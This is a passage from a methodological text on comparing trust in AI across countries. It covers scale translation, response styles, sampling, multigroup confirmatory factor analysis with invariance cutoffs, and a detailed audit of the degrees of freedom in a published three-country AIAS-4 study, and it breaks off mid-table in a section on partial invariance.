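Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, translated the Jian scale into Chinese. The item "I am wary of the system" may have changed meaning in translation. In McGrath and colleagues' American data, it loaded on both trust and distrust, which makes sense because a careful person can be wary of a system they trust. Among 310 Chinese respondents, it loaded 0.80 on distrust and only −0.19 on trust, almost the same loadings as "The system is deceptive".

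The Chinese wording may imply more suspicion than the English. A translator could choose *jǐngtì*, which suggests vigilance, or *dīfang*, which suggests guarding against someone's bad intentions, and either could be translated back into English as "wary". Cai and colleagues print the items only in English, so readers can't see which word they used. The difference could also have other causes. For example, the Americans had each read about a particular system, whereas Cai and colleagues don't mention one for their respondents to judge.

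"I can trust the system" seems to have translated better, with a loading of 0.79 on trust and −0.15 on distrust. But these loadings are not evidence about the item's intercept, which would be lower if the Chinese word for "trust" were stronger than the English one. "I am familiar with the system" was the weakest of the seven trust items in both Chinese and English, so its weakness is probably not due to translation.

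In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) translated the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale into Japanese and tested it on 3,689 people. They dropped the item "Organizations use Artificial Intelligence unethically" because it loaded only 0.17 on the negative factor. The CFI rose from 0.884 to 0.943, partly because they also seem to have let the errors of six pairs of items correlate, judging by the degrees of freedom.

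They argue that Japanese people tend to have more trust in institutions, so the item may measure cynicism about organisations more than attitudes to AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it by interviewing respondents or by fitting a joint model to Japanese and English data. The other two weak items on the negative factor state that AI makes many errors (loading 0.39) and that people use it to spy on others (0.52). All three weak items are factual claims that someone who likes AI can accept. The items about danger or discomfort loaded more strongly, between 0.62 and 0.80. Anyone who compares Japanese scores with English ones has to remove the item from the English scores too.

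In a third case, *Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, Fujikawa, Mori and colleagues surveyed 326 Japanese medical students and residents. About 52 percent agreed with "I am afraid of AI", but only 13 percent agreed that they had strong negative emotions about it. The fear item loaded only 0.30 on the negative factor. For many of these trainees, being afraid of AI evidently did not mean disliking it. Fujikawa and colleagues had used two translators, a back-translation, two expert reviewers, a check by the scale's creator and a pilot with two trainees. The last three steps led to no changes. Perhaps the Japanese wording suggests awe at something powerful, or young doctors anywhere would answer this way.

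A scale can work badly in one country for reasons other than translation. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, gave 289 people in China and 288 in the United States a four-item scale of trust propensity. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a scale's items, was 0.72 in China and 0.26 in the United States, although the scale already had an established English version. A gap this large is a clear reason for caution when comparing the two countries' scores.

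It also undermines one of the study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that trust propensity helped explain the link between having been deceived and trusting physical AI such as robots in China, but not in the United States. Because of measurement error, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of alpha. A true correlation of 0.40 between propensity and trust in AI would therefore appear as about 0.34 in China and 0.20 in the United States, so an effect of the same size in both countries could easily seem to exist only in China.

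### Asking people what they understood

Cognitive interviews are the best way to find out how respondents understand an item. The interviewer asks a clerk to think aloud while answering it, then asks follow-up questions such as "What does 'wary' mean to you here?", "Which system did you have in mind?" and "Why did you choose 4 and not 5?" Researchers have to do this in both countries, because respondents may also understand the English version in a way its writers did not intend.

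Checking whether items are clear is a poor substitute for checking how people understand them. Cai and colleagues asked ten people to evaluate unclear items, but people can find an item clear and still understand it differently from readers of the original. Two Japanese trainees could read "I am afraid of AI" without difficulty, but this doesn't show what they were afraid of.

The number of interviews also affects whether a pilot catches a misreading. If one person in ten misreads an item in a particular way, a pilot with two people has a 19 percent chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9²). With ten people the chance is 65 percent, and with twenty it is 88 percent. Interviews can't show how far a misreading shifts a country's average, so researchers still need to run the statistical tests afterward.

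### What "AI" brings to mind

Even with a perfect translation, respondents must decide what "AI" or "the system" refers to. Suppose that people in countries A and B both rate their trust in chatbots at an average of 4.0 out of 5 and their trust in government surveillance cameras at 2.5. When they read "AI", 80 percent of respondents in A think of chatbots and 20 percent think of cameras, while in B the split is 40 to 60. Average trust in "AI" would then be 3.7 in A and 3.1 in B, even though people in both countries trust each technology equally.

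- Average in A: 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.7
- Average in B: 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.1

The gap of 0.6 is larger than many gaps reported in the news, even though the two populations agree completely about both technologies. A test of invariance could easily miss the problem, because the people who think of cameras give lower answers to every item.

The problem arises even in a laboratory. *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of how people use pointing cues, piloted the Jian scale with videos, and some participants thought "the system" meant the stage set. The researchers replaced "system" with "arm", against published advice not to alter the items. They were probably right, because an unaltered item is useless if people apply it to the wrong object, but the change makes their scores harder to compare with those from other studies.

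Defining AI for respondents helps only if the definition works in both places. Zhang and colleagues asked separately about "embodied" and "disembodied" AI and gave examples of each. Their embodied examples ranged from robotic vacuum cleaners to military robots, which few people would trust equally. They listed smart speakers as embodied but Tmall Genie, a Chinese smart speaker, as disembodied, and most Americans will not have heard of it. In *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024) took a more careful approach in Germany, defining AI at the start and naming a field in every item, such as "at work" or "in medicine and healthcare". This narrows what people might imagine, but "AI in healthcare" could still mean a scanner in one country and a chatbot in another.

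A researcher can go further and give everyone the same thing to judge.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A named system | Respondents judge one product | The product may be unavailable in one country or work worse in its language |
| A shared video | Respondents see the same behaviour | The video needs dubbing or subtitles, and viewers have nothing at stake |
| A vignette (a short written scenario) | The researcher controls how well the system performs, at little expense | The scenario is one more text to translate, and readers fill its gaps from experience |

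McGrath and colleagues' written scenario about an assistant that recommends phone plans would need this kind of scrutiny. In a country where one state company sells every plan, readers might rate the assistant low because they find it pointless. All three remedies also narrow the question. A ministry can't learn from ratings of one assistant whether its citizens trust AI in general, though a clear answer about the assistant may be more useful than a vague one about AI.

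### Agreeing and choosing extremes

Response styles also affect how people answer rating scales. The main ones are acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, and extreme responding, a preference for the ends of the scale. He and van de Vijver cite evidence that acquiescence is more common among people of low socioeconomic status in collectivistic cultures, and that adding a midpoint to the scale increases acquiescence. Van de Vijver and Tanzer report a study in which Hispanic respondents in the United States chose extremes more often than white Americans on a five-point scale, but not on a ten-point one. Response styles therefore depend on the format of the scale as well as the respondents, and a ranking of countries by response style on one questionnaire may not hold on another.

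Extreme responding changes averages whenever opinion leans to one side. Suppose that in both country A and country B, 60 percent of clerks view the system favourably, 20 percent are neutral and 20 percent view it unfavourably. Half of the clerks with an opinion in A choose an end of the five-point scale, but only a tenth do in B. The average is then 3.60 in A and 3.44 in B, although opinion is divided the same way in both countries.

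Gnambs and colleagues look for such habits by calculating the percentage of each person's answers that fall at the ends of the scale and the percentage at the midpoint. They also measure how little a person's answers vary, by squaring the share of answers in each category and adding up the squares. Someone who gives the same answer to all nine items scores 1, and someone with six 4s and three 3s scores (6/9)² + (3/9)² = 0.56. They found little sign of bias in their German sample. But these measures can't separate habits from opinions when every item is favourable to AI, since an enthusiast will also tick "strongly agree" nine times.

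**Balanced wording** is the simplest remedy for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content. When half the items are unfavourable and reverse-scored, acquiescence cancels out of the total. Balanced wording does not correct extreme responding, because an extreme answer is still extreme after reversal. It can also disturb the factor structure. Fujikawa and colleagues translated a scale with six favourable and six unfavourable items. All twelve formed a single factor in the original study, but in Japan the favourable and unfavourable items formed separate factors (CFI 0.914, against 0.804 for one factor). Fujikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the split may only reflect wording and suggest that a single total may still be better for international comparison. Gnambs and colleagues left out unfavourable items to save interview time, which is reasonable for a survey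 within Germany but riskier for comparisons between countries, where acquiescence may differ more.

**Anchoring vignettes** describe an imaginary person whose trust respondents rate on the same scale as their own. They serve a different purpose from the scenarios in the last table. One might read: "Maria accepts the system's recommendation in routine cases but reworks every refusal. How much does Maria trust the system?"

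| | Rating of own trust | Rating of Maria's trust | Position relative to Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk in A | 4 | 3 | Above |
| Clerk in B | 3 | 2 | Above |

The clerk in A gives higher numbers to everyone, so the difference disappears when the analyst compares each clerk's self-rating with the rating that clerk gave Maria. This can correct for habits that balanced wording does not address, including a reluctance to use the top of the scale. It works only if respondents use the scale in the same way for Maria as for themselves, which modest people may not do, and if respondents in both countries see the same level of trust in her behaviour. The second condition is doubtful here, because reworking every refusal is a sign of deep distrust where clerks need a supervisor's permission to overrule the system, but not where the law requires them to rework refusals. Each vignette also takes up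 interview time and needs translating.

**Modelling the style** means estimating the habit and removing it statistically. Suppose that clerks in B score 0.7 higher than clerks in A on the trust items and 0.3 higher on the distrust items. If agreeing adds equally to both kinds of item, then

habit = (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5

trust = (0.7 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.2

Under the model, clerks in B are 0.2 points more trusting, and the rest of the gap is answering habit. But if trust and distrust are separate attitudes, clerks in B may really have more of both, and the model would remove part of a true difference. He and van de Vijver warn that style corrections in general can do this.

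A cruder correction subtracts each person's average answer from all their answers. If the scale has only trust items, this gives everyone an average of zero and removes any difference in average trust between countries, real or not. Estimating each person's answering habits from many unrelated questions is safer, but the survey needs room for those questions.

### Who answers

Even with careful wording, answers from two countries aren't comparable if the samples contain different kinds of people. The two samples in Cai and colleagues' study had average ages of 22 and 25, and about nine in ten respondents had at least a college education. Yamaguchi and colleagues' Japanese respondents were 52 on average. Comparing these groups would mean comparing young graduates with middle-aged people as much as China with Japan.

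Experience with AI is harder to see than age and may matter more. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' data, how often people used generative AI correlated 0.31 with positive attitudes. If the relation is similar elsewhere, a sample that uses AI one standard deviation more than another will score about 0.3 standard deviations higher, even if there is no cultural difference between them.

Online panels add further differences between samples. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Credamo in China and Prolific in the United States. Members of the two panels may differ in their experience of AI and their reasons for answering surveys, even though their average ages were close, at 29 and 28. Some of the Chinese respondents answered in September 2024, before the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became world news in January 2025, while all of the Americans answered afterward. Rules for discarding careless answers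 can also change a sample. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a third of their 5,575 responses for failed attention checks, and a study with a looser rule in another country would keep more people who tick boxes at random.

Setting the same quotas for age, education and occupation in both countries removes some of these differences. For the rest, researchers can measure experience of AI and adjust for it, but people who trust AI are more likely to use it, so comparing only people with equal use may hide part of any real difference in trust. Another safeguard is to include two countries that share a language. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) gave a four-item attitude scale to people in Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. If Britons and Americans who read the same English text differ from each other as much as either group differs from Poles, translation is unlikely to be the main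 reason for the differences.

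## Testing configural, metric and scalar invariance

Once the clerks in both countries have returned their forms, the researcher can check whether the items worked the same way in each. The usual method is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which Jöreskog introduced in 1971. The analyst fits one factor model to all the countries at once, then forces more and more of its parameters to be equal across countries and checks how much worse the model reproduces the answers. If an item's loading is the same in A and B, one shared loading will describe both countries about as well as two separate ones, whereas if the loadings differ, the shared one will be a compromise that describes neither country well.

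### Four steps, each stricter than the last

Suppose the trust scale has four items. Each country then supplies 14 numbers for the model to explain: four average answers, four variances and six covariances. The analyst works through these steps:

1. Fit the one-factor model in each country alone. It has four loadings, four intercepts and four error variances, so 12 parameters have to account for 14 numbers, which leaves two degrees of freedom.
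2. Fit the same structure in both countries together, with every parameter free to differ. This is the configural model, and its fit is the benchmark for the later steps.
3. Make each item's loading equal in A and B (the metric model).
4. Make each item's intercept equal as well, but let average trust differ between the countries (the scalar model).

| Model | Free parameters | Degrees of freedom |
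|---|---|---|
| Configural | 24 | 28 − 24 = 4 |
| Metric | 24 − 4 loadings + 1 variance of trust = 21 | 28 − 21 = 7 |
| Scalar | 21 − 4 intercepts + 1 average of trust = 18 | 28 − 18 = 10 |

With *p* items, one factor and *G* countries, the metric and scalar steps each add (*p* − 1)(*G* − 1) degrees of freedom. Readers can therefore check whether a published table describes the intended models.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) follow the same sequence in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. At the configural stage, they also want every item to have a standardised loading above 0.3 or 0.4.

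Researchers tend to rush the test of the configural model. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, blames a tradition in factor analysis of disregarding proper model tests. This matters because each later step checks only whether added constraints worsen the fit. If a one-factor model is equally wrong in two countries, setting its loadings equal may not worsen the fit, and the scale will look invariant even though nobody knows what its factor represents.

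Researchers can't test configural invariance on a three-item scale, such as the short form of the Jian scale, because its model fits almost any data. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues therefore assumed configural invariance for their three questions about trusting people.

### Giving trust a unit and a zero

Trust has no natural unit. If an analyst doubled every clerk's trust score and halved every loading, the expected answers would stay the same, so no data could show which version was right. The zero point is also arbitrary. The analyst has to fix the unit and the zero point before software can find a unique solution, which psychometricians call identifying the model. One way is to set average trust to 0 and its variance to 1. Another is to choose one item as a marker and set its loading to 1 and its intercept to 0, so that trust is measured on that item's scale.

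In the configural model, the analyst sets the unit of the trust factor separately for each country. Once the loadings are constrained to be equal, the unit set in country A also applies in country B, so the variance of trust in B can be estimated. Klopp (2023) states the rule as "Apply the scaling restriction in one group only!" Klopp also proves that, when analysts follow this rule, neither the scaling method nor the choice of marker affects the fit of the metric model. An analyst who leaves the variance at 1 in both countries is also testing whether trust varies equally within them, which has nothing to do with how the items work.

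The zero point needs the same care when the analyst constrains the intercepts to be equal. Suppose the scale works the same way in both countries, with loadings of 0.8, but clerks in B trust the system half a unit more. Their average answer to every item is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 higher. If the analyst sets average trust to 0 in A and leaves it free in B, the software estimates 0.5 for B and the model fits. If the analyst sets it to 0 in both countries, the model predicts identical averages, and the gap of 0.4 on all four items counts as misfit. With 500 clerks per country and an error variance of 0.36, this mistake would raise the chi-square by about 50 for a single degree of freedom. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the averages aren't comparable, because the model treats a real difference in trust as misfit.

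### Answers in a few categories

The straight-line model treats an answer as a point on a continuous scale, but a clerk can tick only 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A model for ordered categories assumes that an unobserved continuous response lies behind the tick. A five-point item has four cut points, called thresholds, along this response. The clerk ticks 4 if the response falls between the third and fourth thresholds, and 5 if it lies above the fourth. Sokolov (2019) explains in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance* that scalar invariance in this model requires equal thresholds instead of equal intercepts.

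Thresholds can reveal a fault that an intercept would partly hide. Suppose the continuous response is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds in A are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. In B, the translator chose a more emphatic phrase for "strongly agree", which moves the top threshold to 2.0.

| Average of the continuous response in both countries | Average tick in A | Average tick in B | Gap |
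|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.78 | 0.15 |

The stronger phrase makes little difference when clerks are neutral and more than three times as much difference when they are favourable, so no single intercept shift could describe both rows.

Many analysts treat items with five or more options as continuous, which is simpler and often harmless, but the choice can determine the result. In *Assessing mathematics anxiety with the AMAS*, Rossi, Cipora and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire in four countries and found that whether invariance held depended heavily on the estimator, the method the software uses to find the parameters. Hirschfeld and von Brachel's (2014) tutorial, *Multiple-Group confirmatory factor analysis in R*, covers both continuous and ordered items in the free statistics program R.

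### What chi-square, CFI and RMSEA measure

A model fits if it reproduces the averages and covariances in the data. In *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs*, McNeish and Wolf (2023) distinguish this from explaining variance, the usual aim of a regression. A model can therefore fit perfectly even when the scale's items are weak and noisy.

Chi-square (χ²) is the total discrepancy between model and data, multiplied by roughly the number of respondents. If the model is correct, chi-square should be close to its degrees of freedom, apart from chance variation. To test one step of the sequence, the analyst subtracts the looser model's chi-square from the stricter model's, does the same with the degrees of freedom, and checks whether the chi-square difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce for that difference in degrees of freedom.

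The chi-square test multiplies misfit by sample size, so the same slight misfit can pass in a small sample and lead to rejection in a large one. Suppose a model tested on 1,000 respondents has a chi-square of 18 on 9 degrees of freedom, just above the 16.9 at which an analyst would conventionally reject it. The excess over the degrees of freedom is 9, and it grows in proportion to sample size. With 10,000 respondents and the same misfit, the excess would be about 90, and the analyst would clearly reject the model. With 250 respondents it would be about 2, and the model would pass. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that other indices were much less sensitive to sample size and better at detecting items that differ between groups.

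The CFI compares the excess with that of the baseline model of unrelated items, marked here with a zero:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Both excesses grow with the sample, so their ratio stays fairly stable. The RMSEA also adjusts for sample size, but with several countries, some programs multiply it by the square root of the number of countries and others don't. The same three-country data can therefore give an RMSEA 1.7 times higher in one program than in another, which makes a fixed limit hard to apply.

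### Where .010 and .015 come from

Most researchers accept the stricter of two models if the CFI falls by no more than .010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than .015. Cheung and Rensvold proposed the CFI limit in 2002. Chen proposed the pair of limits in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007), which describes two sets of simulations. In such simulations, a researcher generates answers from imaginary groups whose loadings or intercepts are known to be equal or unequal, then looks for a change in fit that separates the two cases.

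The limits come from Chen's simulations, which, according to Sokolov, compared two groups. Sokolov says the limits apply when the groups are similar in size and each has more than 300 people. Sokolov also presents the limits as a joint rule, in which a fall in the CFI indicates a problem when it is supported by a rise in the RMSEA (and in a third index, the SRMR). Many researchers instead apply each limit separately, so a scale can fail one version of the rule and pass the other.

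Other simulations produced other limits.

| Proposed by | Intended for | CFI may fall by | RMSEA may rise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Two groups | .010 | .015 |
| Meade and colleagues | General use | .002 | None given |
| Rutkowski and Svetina, 2014 | Loadings, 10 or 20 groups | .020 | .030 |
| Rutkowski and Svetina, 2017 | Loadings, many groups, ordered answers | .004 | .050 |
| Rutkowski and Svetina, 2017 | Thresholds, many groups, ordered answers | .004 | .010 |

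A tenfold range in the CFI limit is uncomfortable, but the settings differ in ways that matter.

The stricter limit of .002 suits large samples. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, a review of such simulations, concludes that with this limit 400 respondents are enough to detect only large differences, while 800 give adequate power. A small study that finds no violation may have had too few respondents to detect one.

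A one-factor model of four items has only two degrees of freedom per country, which makes the RMSEA extremely unstable. With 300 respondents, a chi-square 2 points above its degrees of freedom, which can easily happen by chance, gives an RMSEA of 0.058 on two degrees of freedom and 0.018 on twenty. Chance alone could therefore raise the RMSEA by several times the 0.015 limit.

Rutkowski and Svetina simulated comparisons of 10 to 20 groups, such as countries, and found that chi-square tests rejected invariance even in data generated to be fully invariant. Sokolov simulated 10 to 50 groups under 81 conditions. The CFI could usually distinguish full invariance from large violations but sometimes missed small ones, and the RMSEA did worse. Sokolov recommends new cutoffs but urges great caution in using them.

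Whether a model passes also depends on the cutoff chosen for overall fit. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed responses to a 12-item scale from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. When the model was fitted separately in each country, using survey weights, it met a minimum of .90 for the CFI and a related index in 37 countries, but a minimum of .95 in only 24. When all 68 were analysed together, metric invariance held but scalar invariance failed.

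A better approach is to derive limits for each study. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, point out that fixed limits are valid only in settings similar to the simulations behind them, so they use simulation to generate tailored limits. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* does this for invariance tests and provides free software that simulates the changes in fit to expect, given the researcher's model and the features of the data. These tailored limits deserve to replace fixed ones in two-country studies. The researcher must still judge how large a difference between items is worth detecting, which depends on the size of the gap they hope to report.

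### The AIAS-4 in Poland, Britain and the United States

Talik and colleagues applied these steps to the AIAS-4 with 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. The scale measures general attitude to AI, not trust. But its four statements are short and plain, so one would hope they are no more likely to fail these tests than statements about trust.

Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 10:

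1. "I believe that AI will improve my life."
2. "I believe that AI will improve my work."
3. "I think I will use AI technology in the future."
4. "I think AI technology is positive for humanity."

Two psychologists independently translated the items into Polish, then agreed on a final version. They chose not to use back-translation. The British and American answers came from the scale's original validation study.

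| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.855 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Metric | 17.694 | 9 | .997 | 0.031 |
| Partial metric (item 4's loading free) | 7.351 | 7 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Scalar | 94.526 | 17 | .975 | 0.067 |

The configural model appears to fit perfectly, but it had few degrees of freedom with which to detect misfit. A plain one-factor model would have six across the three countries. Talik and colleagues had noticed a leftover correlation between items 2 and 4 in the Polish data, so they let the errors of those items correlate. This removed one degree of freedom per country, leaving three. The American data had not needed this change, since the plain model fitted them well in the original study (a chi-square of 2.49 on 2 degrees of freedom). Talik and colleagues suggest that their estimation procedure, which relied on repeated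 resampling, may have made the fit look better than it was, but having only three degrees of freedom is a simpler explanation.

Whether the loadings count as equal depends on the rule used. Constraining them to be equal raised the chi-square by 16.839 on 6 degrees of freedom, an increase that would happen by chance about once in a hundred times. The CFI fell by .003, within its .010 limit, but the RMSEA rose by 0.031, twice its limit. Talik and colleagues required the scale to meet each limit separately, so they rejected full metric invariance. The scale would have passed under the joint rule that Sokolov describes but failed under the .002 CFI limit of Meade and colleagues.

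The CFI was also unlikely to reveal misfit, because a given amount of misfit lowers it less when items correlate strongly, as these four do. The printed values imply that the baseline model had an excess chi-square of about 3,100 (77.5 / 0.025), so the CFI would fall by .010 only if the excess for the tested model rose by about 31 points. With a baseline excess of 1,000, a rise of 10 points would produce the same fall.

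When Talik and colleagues freed the loading of item 4, the remaining three passed. They suggest that item 4 concerns humanity while the others concern the respondent's own life, and that people may hold two separate attitudes. That is a sensible guess, but a single item can't establish a second factor. Translation may also have contributed, because the Polish item gives two wordings joined by a slash, "is positive for humanity" and "brings benefits to humanity". But it can't fully explain the result, because the oddest answers to item 4 came from Britain. The standard deviations of the British answers were 5 to 7 percent smaller than the Polish ones on items 1 to 3, but 18 percent smaller on item 4. The American standard deviation on item 4 was 9 percent smaller than the Polish one, although the Americans had read the same English sentence as the British.

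Talik and colleagues then set the intercepts equal across the three countries. Compared with the partial metric model, the CFI fell by .025 and the RMSEA rose by .060, so they rejected scalar invariance and advised against comparing the countries' averages.

### Auditing the scalar model

The scalar model in the table has the wrong number of degrees of freedom. The full metric model has 9. Holding four intercepts equal across three countries adds eight, and freeing average attitude in two of the countries removes two. The scalar model should therefore have 9 + 8 − 2 = 15, but Talik and colleagues report 17.

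The scalar model's 17 degrees of freedom are unlikely to be a misprint, because they are consistent with the reported AIC. In the software used, the AIC equals the chi-square plus twice the number of free parameters. The scalar model has an AIC of 144.526 and a chi-square of 94.526, so it had (144.526 − 94.526) / 2 = 25 free parameters. The three countries supply 3 × 14 = 42 averages, variances and covariances, which leaves 42 − 25 = 17 degrees of freedom. The same calculation reproduces the degrees of freedom of the other three models.

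So Talik and colleagues really did run a model with 17 degrees of freedom. Several models would have that number.

| Model | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Loadings and intercepts equal, average attitude free | 9 + 8 − 2 = 15 |
| The same, with item 4's loading free | 7 + 8 − 2 = 13 |
| Loadings, intercepts and average attitude all equal | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| Loadings and intercepts equal, average attitude free, variance of attitude equal | 15 + 2 = 17 |
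| Loadings and intercepts equal, average attitude free, error covariance of items 2 and 4 equal | 15 + 2 = 17 |

The third row needs the fewest assumptions. Talik and colleagues used AMOS, a program that sets a factor's average to zero in every country unless the user frees it, and they could easily have left it fixed by mistake. If they did, the test counted any real difference in attitude between Poles, Britons and Americans as a failure of the questionnaire. The last two rows would require an extra restriction that they don't mention. In all three rows, the model also sets the loading of item 4 equal across countries, although they had just found that it differs.

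The difference in chi-square that Talik and colleagues report, 71.363 on 10 degrees of freedom, is also wrong. The degrees of freedom match a comparison with the partial metric model (17 − 7), but the difference in chi-square for that comparison is 94.526 − 7.351 = 87.175. A comparison with the full metric model would give 76.832 on 8 degrees of freedom, and one with the configural model 93.671 on 14. No pair of models in the table yields 71.363, which may be left over from an earlier run. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since both 71.363 and 87.175 exceed 29.6, the threshold for significance at the .001 level on 10 degrees of freedom.

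Scalar invariance would probably have failed in a correct test too. A rough calculation from the published averages, standard deviations and alphas suggests that forcing average attitude to be equal would add 20 to 25 points to the chi-square. Without that restriction, the chi-square would be about 70 on 15 degrees of freedom and the CFI about .982, which is .015 below the full metric model. That drop exceeds the usual limit, but by much less than the printed drop of .025 does.

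The item averages point the same way.

| Country | Average of items 1, 2 and 4 | Average of item 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 5.33 | 5.83 | 0.50 |
| United Kingdom | 5.24 | 6.19 | 0.95 |
| United States | 5.83 | 7.14 | 1.31 |

The four items have similar loadings, so a more favourable attitude should raise all of them by similar amounts and leave the last column roughly constant. But relative to the other items, Americans score 0.8 points higher than Poles on item 3, with a standard error of about 0.1. Americans are more likely to say that they will use AI than Poles with an equally favourable attitude.

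This affects the ranking of countries. With all four items included, Britons score 0.02 points higher than Poles, but without item 3 they score 0.09 points lower. Both gaps are well within sampling error, but a ranking would still place one country above the other. The American lead over Poland shrinks from 0.71 to 0.50 points without item 3.

Translation is not the obvious reason for that lead, since Americans also score 0.68 points higher than Britons on the four items. Translation might partly explain why item 3 is relatively high in both English-speaking samples, but recruitment could explain it equally well. The British respondents came from Prolific, an online platform whose members may expect to use AI more than most people. The Poles answered through a Polish research company and were on average seven or eight years older than the other two groups.

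The published figures are not enough to determine which scalar model Talik and colleagues ran, how badly the correct one fits, or whether freeing one or two intercepts (known as partial invariance) would make the comparison valid. They offer to share the raw data, and someone with access to it could answer all three questions in an afternoon.

### What to look for in a report

Errors in published invariance tests are common. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* recalculated the degrees of freedom for 302 invariance tests in 128 studies. In about a quarter of the articles, at least one reported value did not match the recalculated one, and mismatches were more common for metric and scalar models. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* examined 929 comparisons between groups or over time in articles with open data. The original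 researchers had tested invariance for only 4 percent of these comparisons, and none of the reported tests could be reproduced. Of 174 new tests run for the paper, 26 percent reached scalar invariance.

Before a reader can judge a claim that a trust scale is invariant, the report has to give:

- the items and answer options in every language, with any changes to the original
- the number of respondents in each country and the fit of the model in each country alone
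- every correlated error in the model, and whether the researchers added it after seeing the data
- the estimator, and whether it treated answers as continuous or ordered
- how the researchers set the unit and zero of the factor, and in which countries they left its average free in the scalar model
- chi-square, degrees of freedom, CFI and RMSEA for every model, so that readers can redo the subtractions
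- the limits for accepting a model, and why they suit that number of countries and respondents
- the loadings and intercepts by country, preferably with the data and code

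## What to do when invariance fails

When the clerks' answers fail the scalar test, the researcher should first find out which item caused the failure and why. Each of the remaining options allows less comparison than the one before.

| Choice | What the researcher can still compare | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free the item's loading or intercept | Average trust, as a factor | The result depends on the items that stay equal |
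| Drop the item in every country | Average trust, on a shorter scale | The scale may no longer cover the whole idea |
| Compare only relations | Slopes and covariances, if the loadings are equal | No ranking of countries |
| Give up comparing levels | Each country alone, and perhaps its changes over time | No answer to the original question |

### Finding the item and its cause

Analysts use modification indices to find the item responsible. Each index estimates how much the chi-square would fall if the model let one loading or intercept differ between countries. This works acceptably for four items in two countries. With 12 items in 68 countries there are 816 intercepts, and at the 5 percent level about 40 of them would look faulty by chance.

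*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) shows that the results of such searches can be unstable. Bratt analysed three questions about trusting other people and three about trusting political institutions, using 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. Twelve countries took part in every round. Some faults recurred, such as the one with the legal-system question in Finland, but many others appeared in some rounds and not in others, so a fault found in a single sample is a weak reason to change a scale.

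A failed invariance test doesn't show why it failed, so researchers need other methods to find the cause. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) suggests that this may be why so few researchers test invariance. Suppose clerks in B score unexpectedly low on "I accept recommendations without checking them". Interviews might show that the translator used a word closer to "blindly", in which case the researcher can correct the item and ask again. They might instead show that the law in B requires clerks to check every refusal. The low score would then reflect the law and not the wording, and a ministry would probably want to read about it.

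Dropping items can leave a study with little to compare. *Testing the Measurement Invariance of Political Trust across the Globe* (Breustedt, 2018) examined six items on trust in political institutions in 32 democracies. Breustedt had to drop the item on the civil service, which some people may see as an arm of the government and others as a neutral body. The remaining items then had a common structure in 19 countries, and full invariance held in only three, all post-communist.

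Comparing only the relations between variables is safer, but equal loadings don't make every relation comparable. Talik and colleagues' attitude scale includes the item "I think I will use AI technology in the future". A clerk close to retirement may disagree with this however much she likes AI, so age affects her answer directly as well as through attitude. If one country's clerks are closer to retirement, the link between age and attitude will look different there. The analyst can detect this only by adding age to the model.

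A researcher who gives up comparing levels of trust across countries may still be able to compare changes. Bratt tested the six questions over time within each of 31 countries. In all but two, no more than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts differed between rounds. In the same model, between 30 and 66 percent differed across countries. A ministry might therefore learn that trust has risen in country A and fallen in country B, even if it can't tell which country trusts more.

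### Partial invariance and the choice of anchors

In 1989 Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed what is now probably the most common response to a failed test, which is to keep the loadings and intercepts equal across cultures for items that behave alike and let them differ for the rest. Psychometricians call the equal items anchors because only they affect the estimated gap in average trust. When an item's intercept is free, the model can attribute any difference in the item's average to that intercept.

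With partial invariance, researchers can therefore compare or rank countries by their factor averages, but not by their plain averages, which still include the faulty item.

The weak point of the method is the choice of anchors. Imagine four items, each with a loading of 0.8 in both countries.

| Item | Average in A | Average in B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is reliable | 3.6 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
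| 2. The system's recommendations are accurate | 3.5 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| 3. I am comfortable depending on the system | 3.4 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 4. I accept recommendations without checking them | 3.2 | 2.8 | −0.4 |

The estimated gap in trust is the anchors' gap divided by their loading:

| Anchors | Gap in trust, B minus A | What the model implies about the other items |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.4 / 0.8 = +0.5 | Intercepts of items 3 and 4 are 0.8 lower in B |
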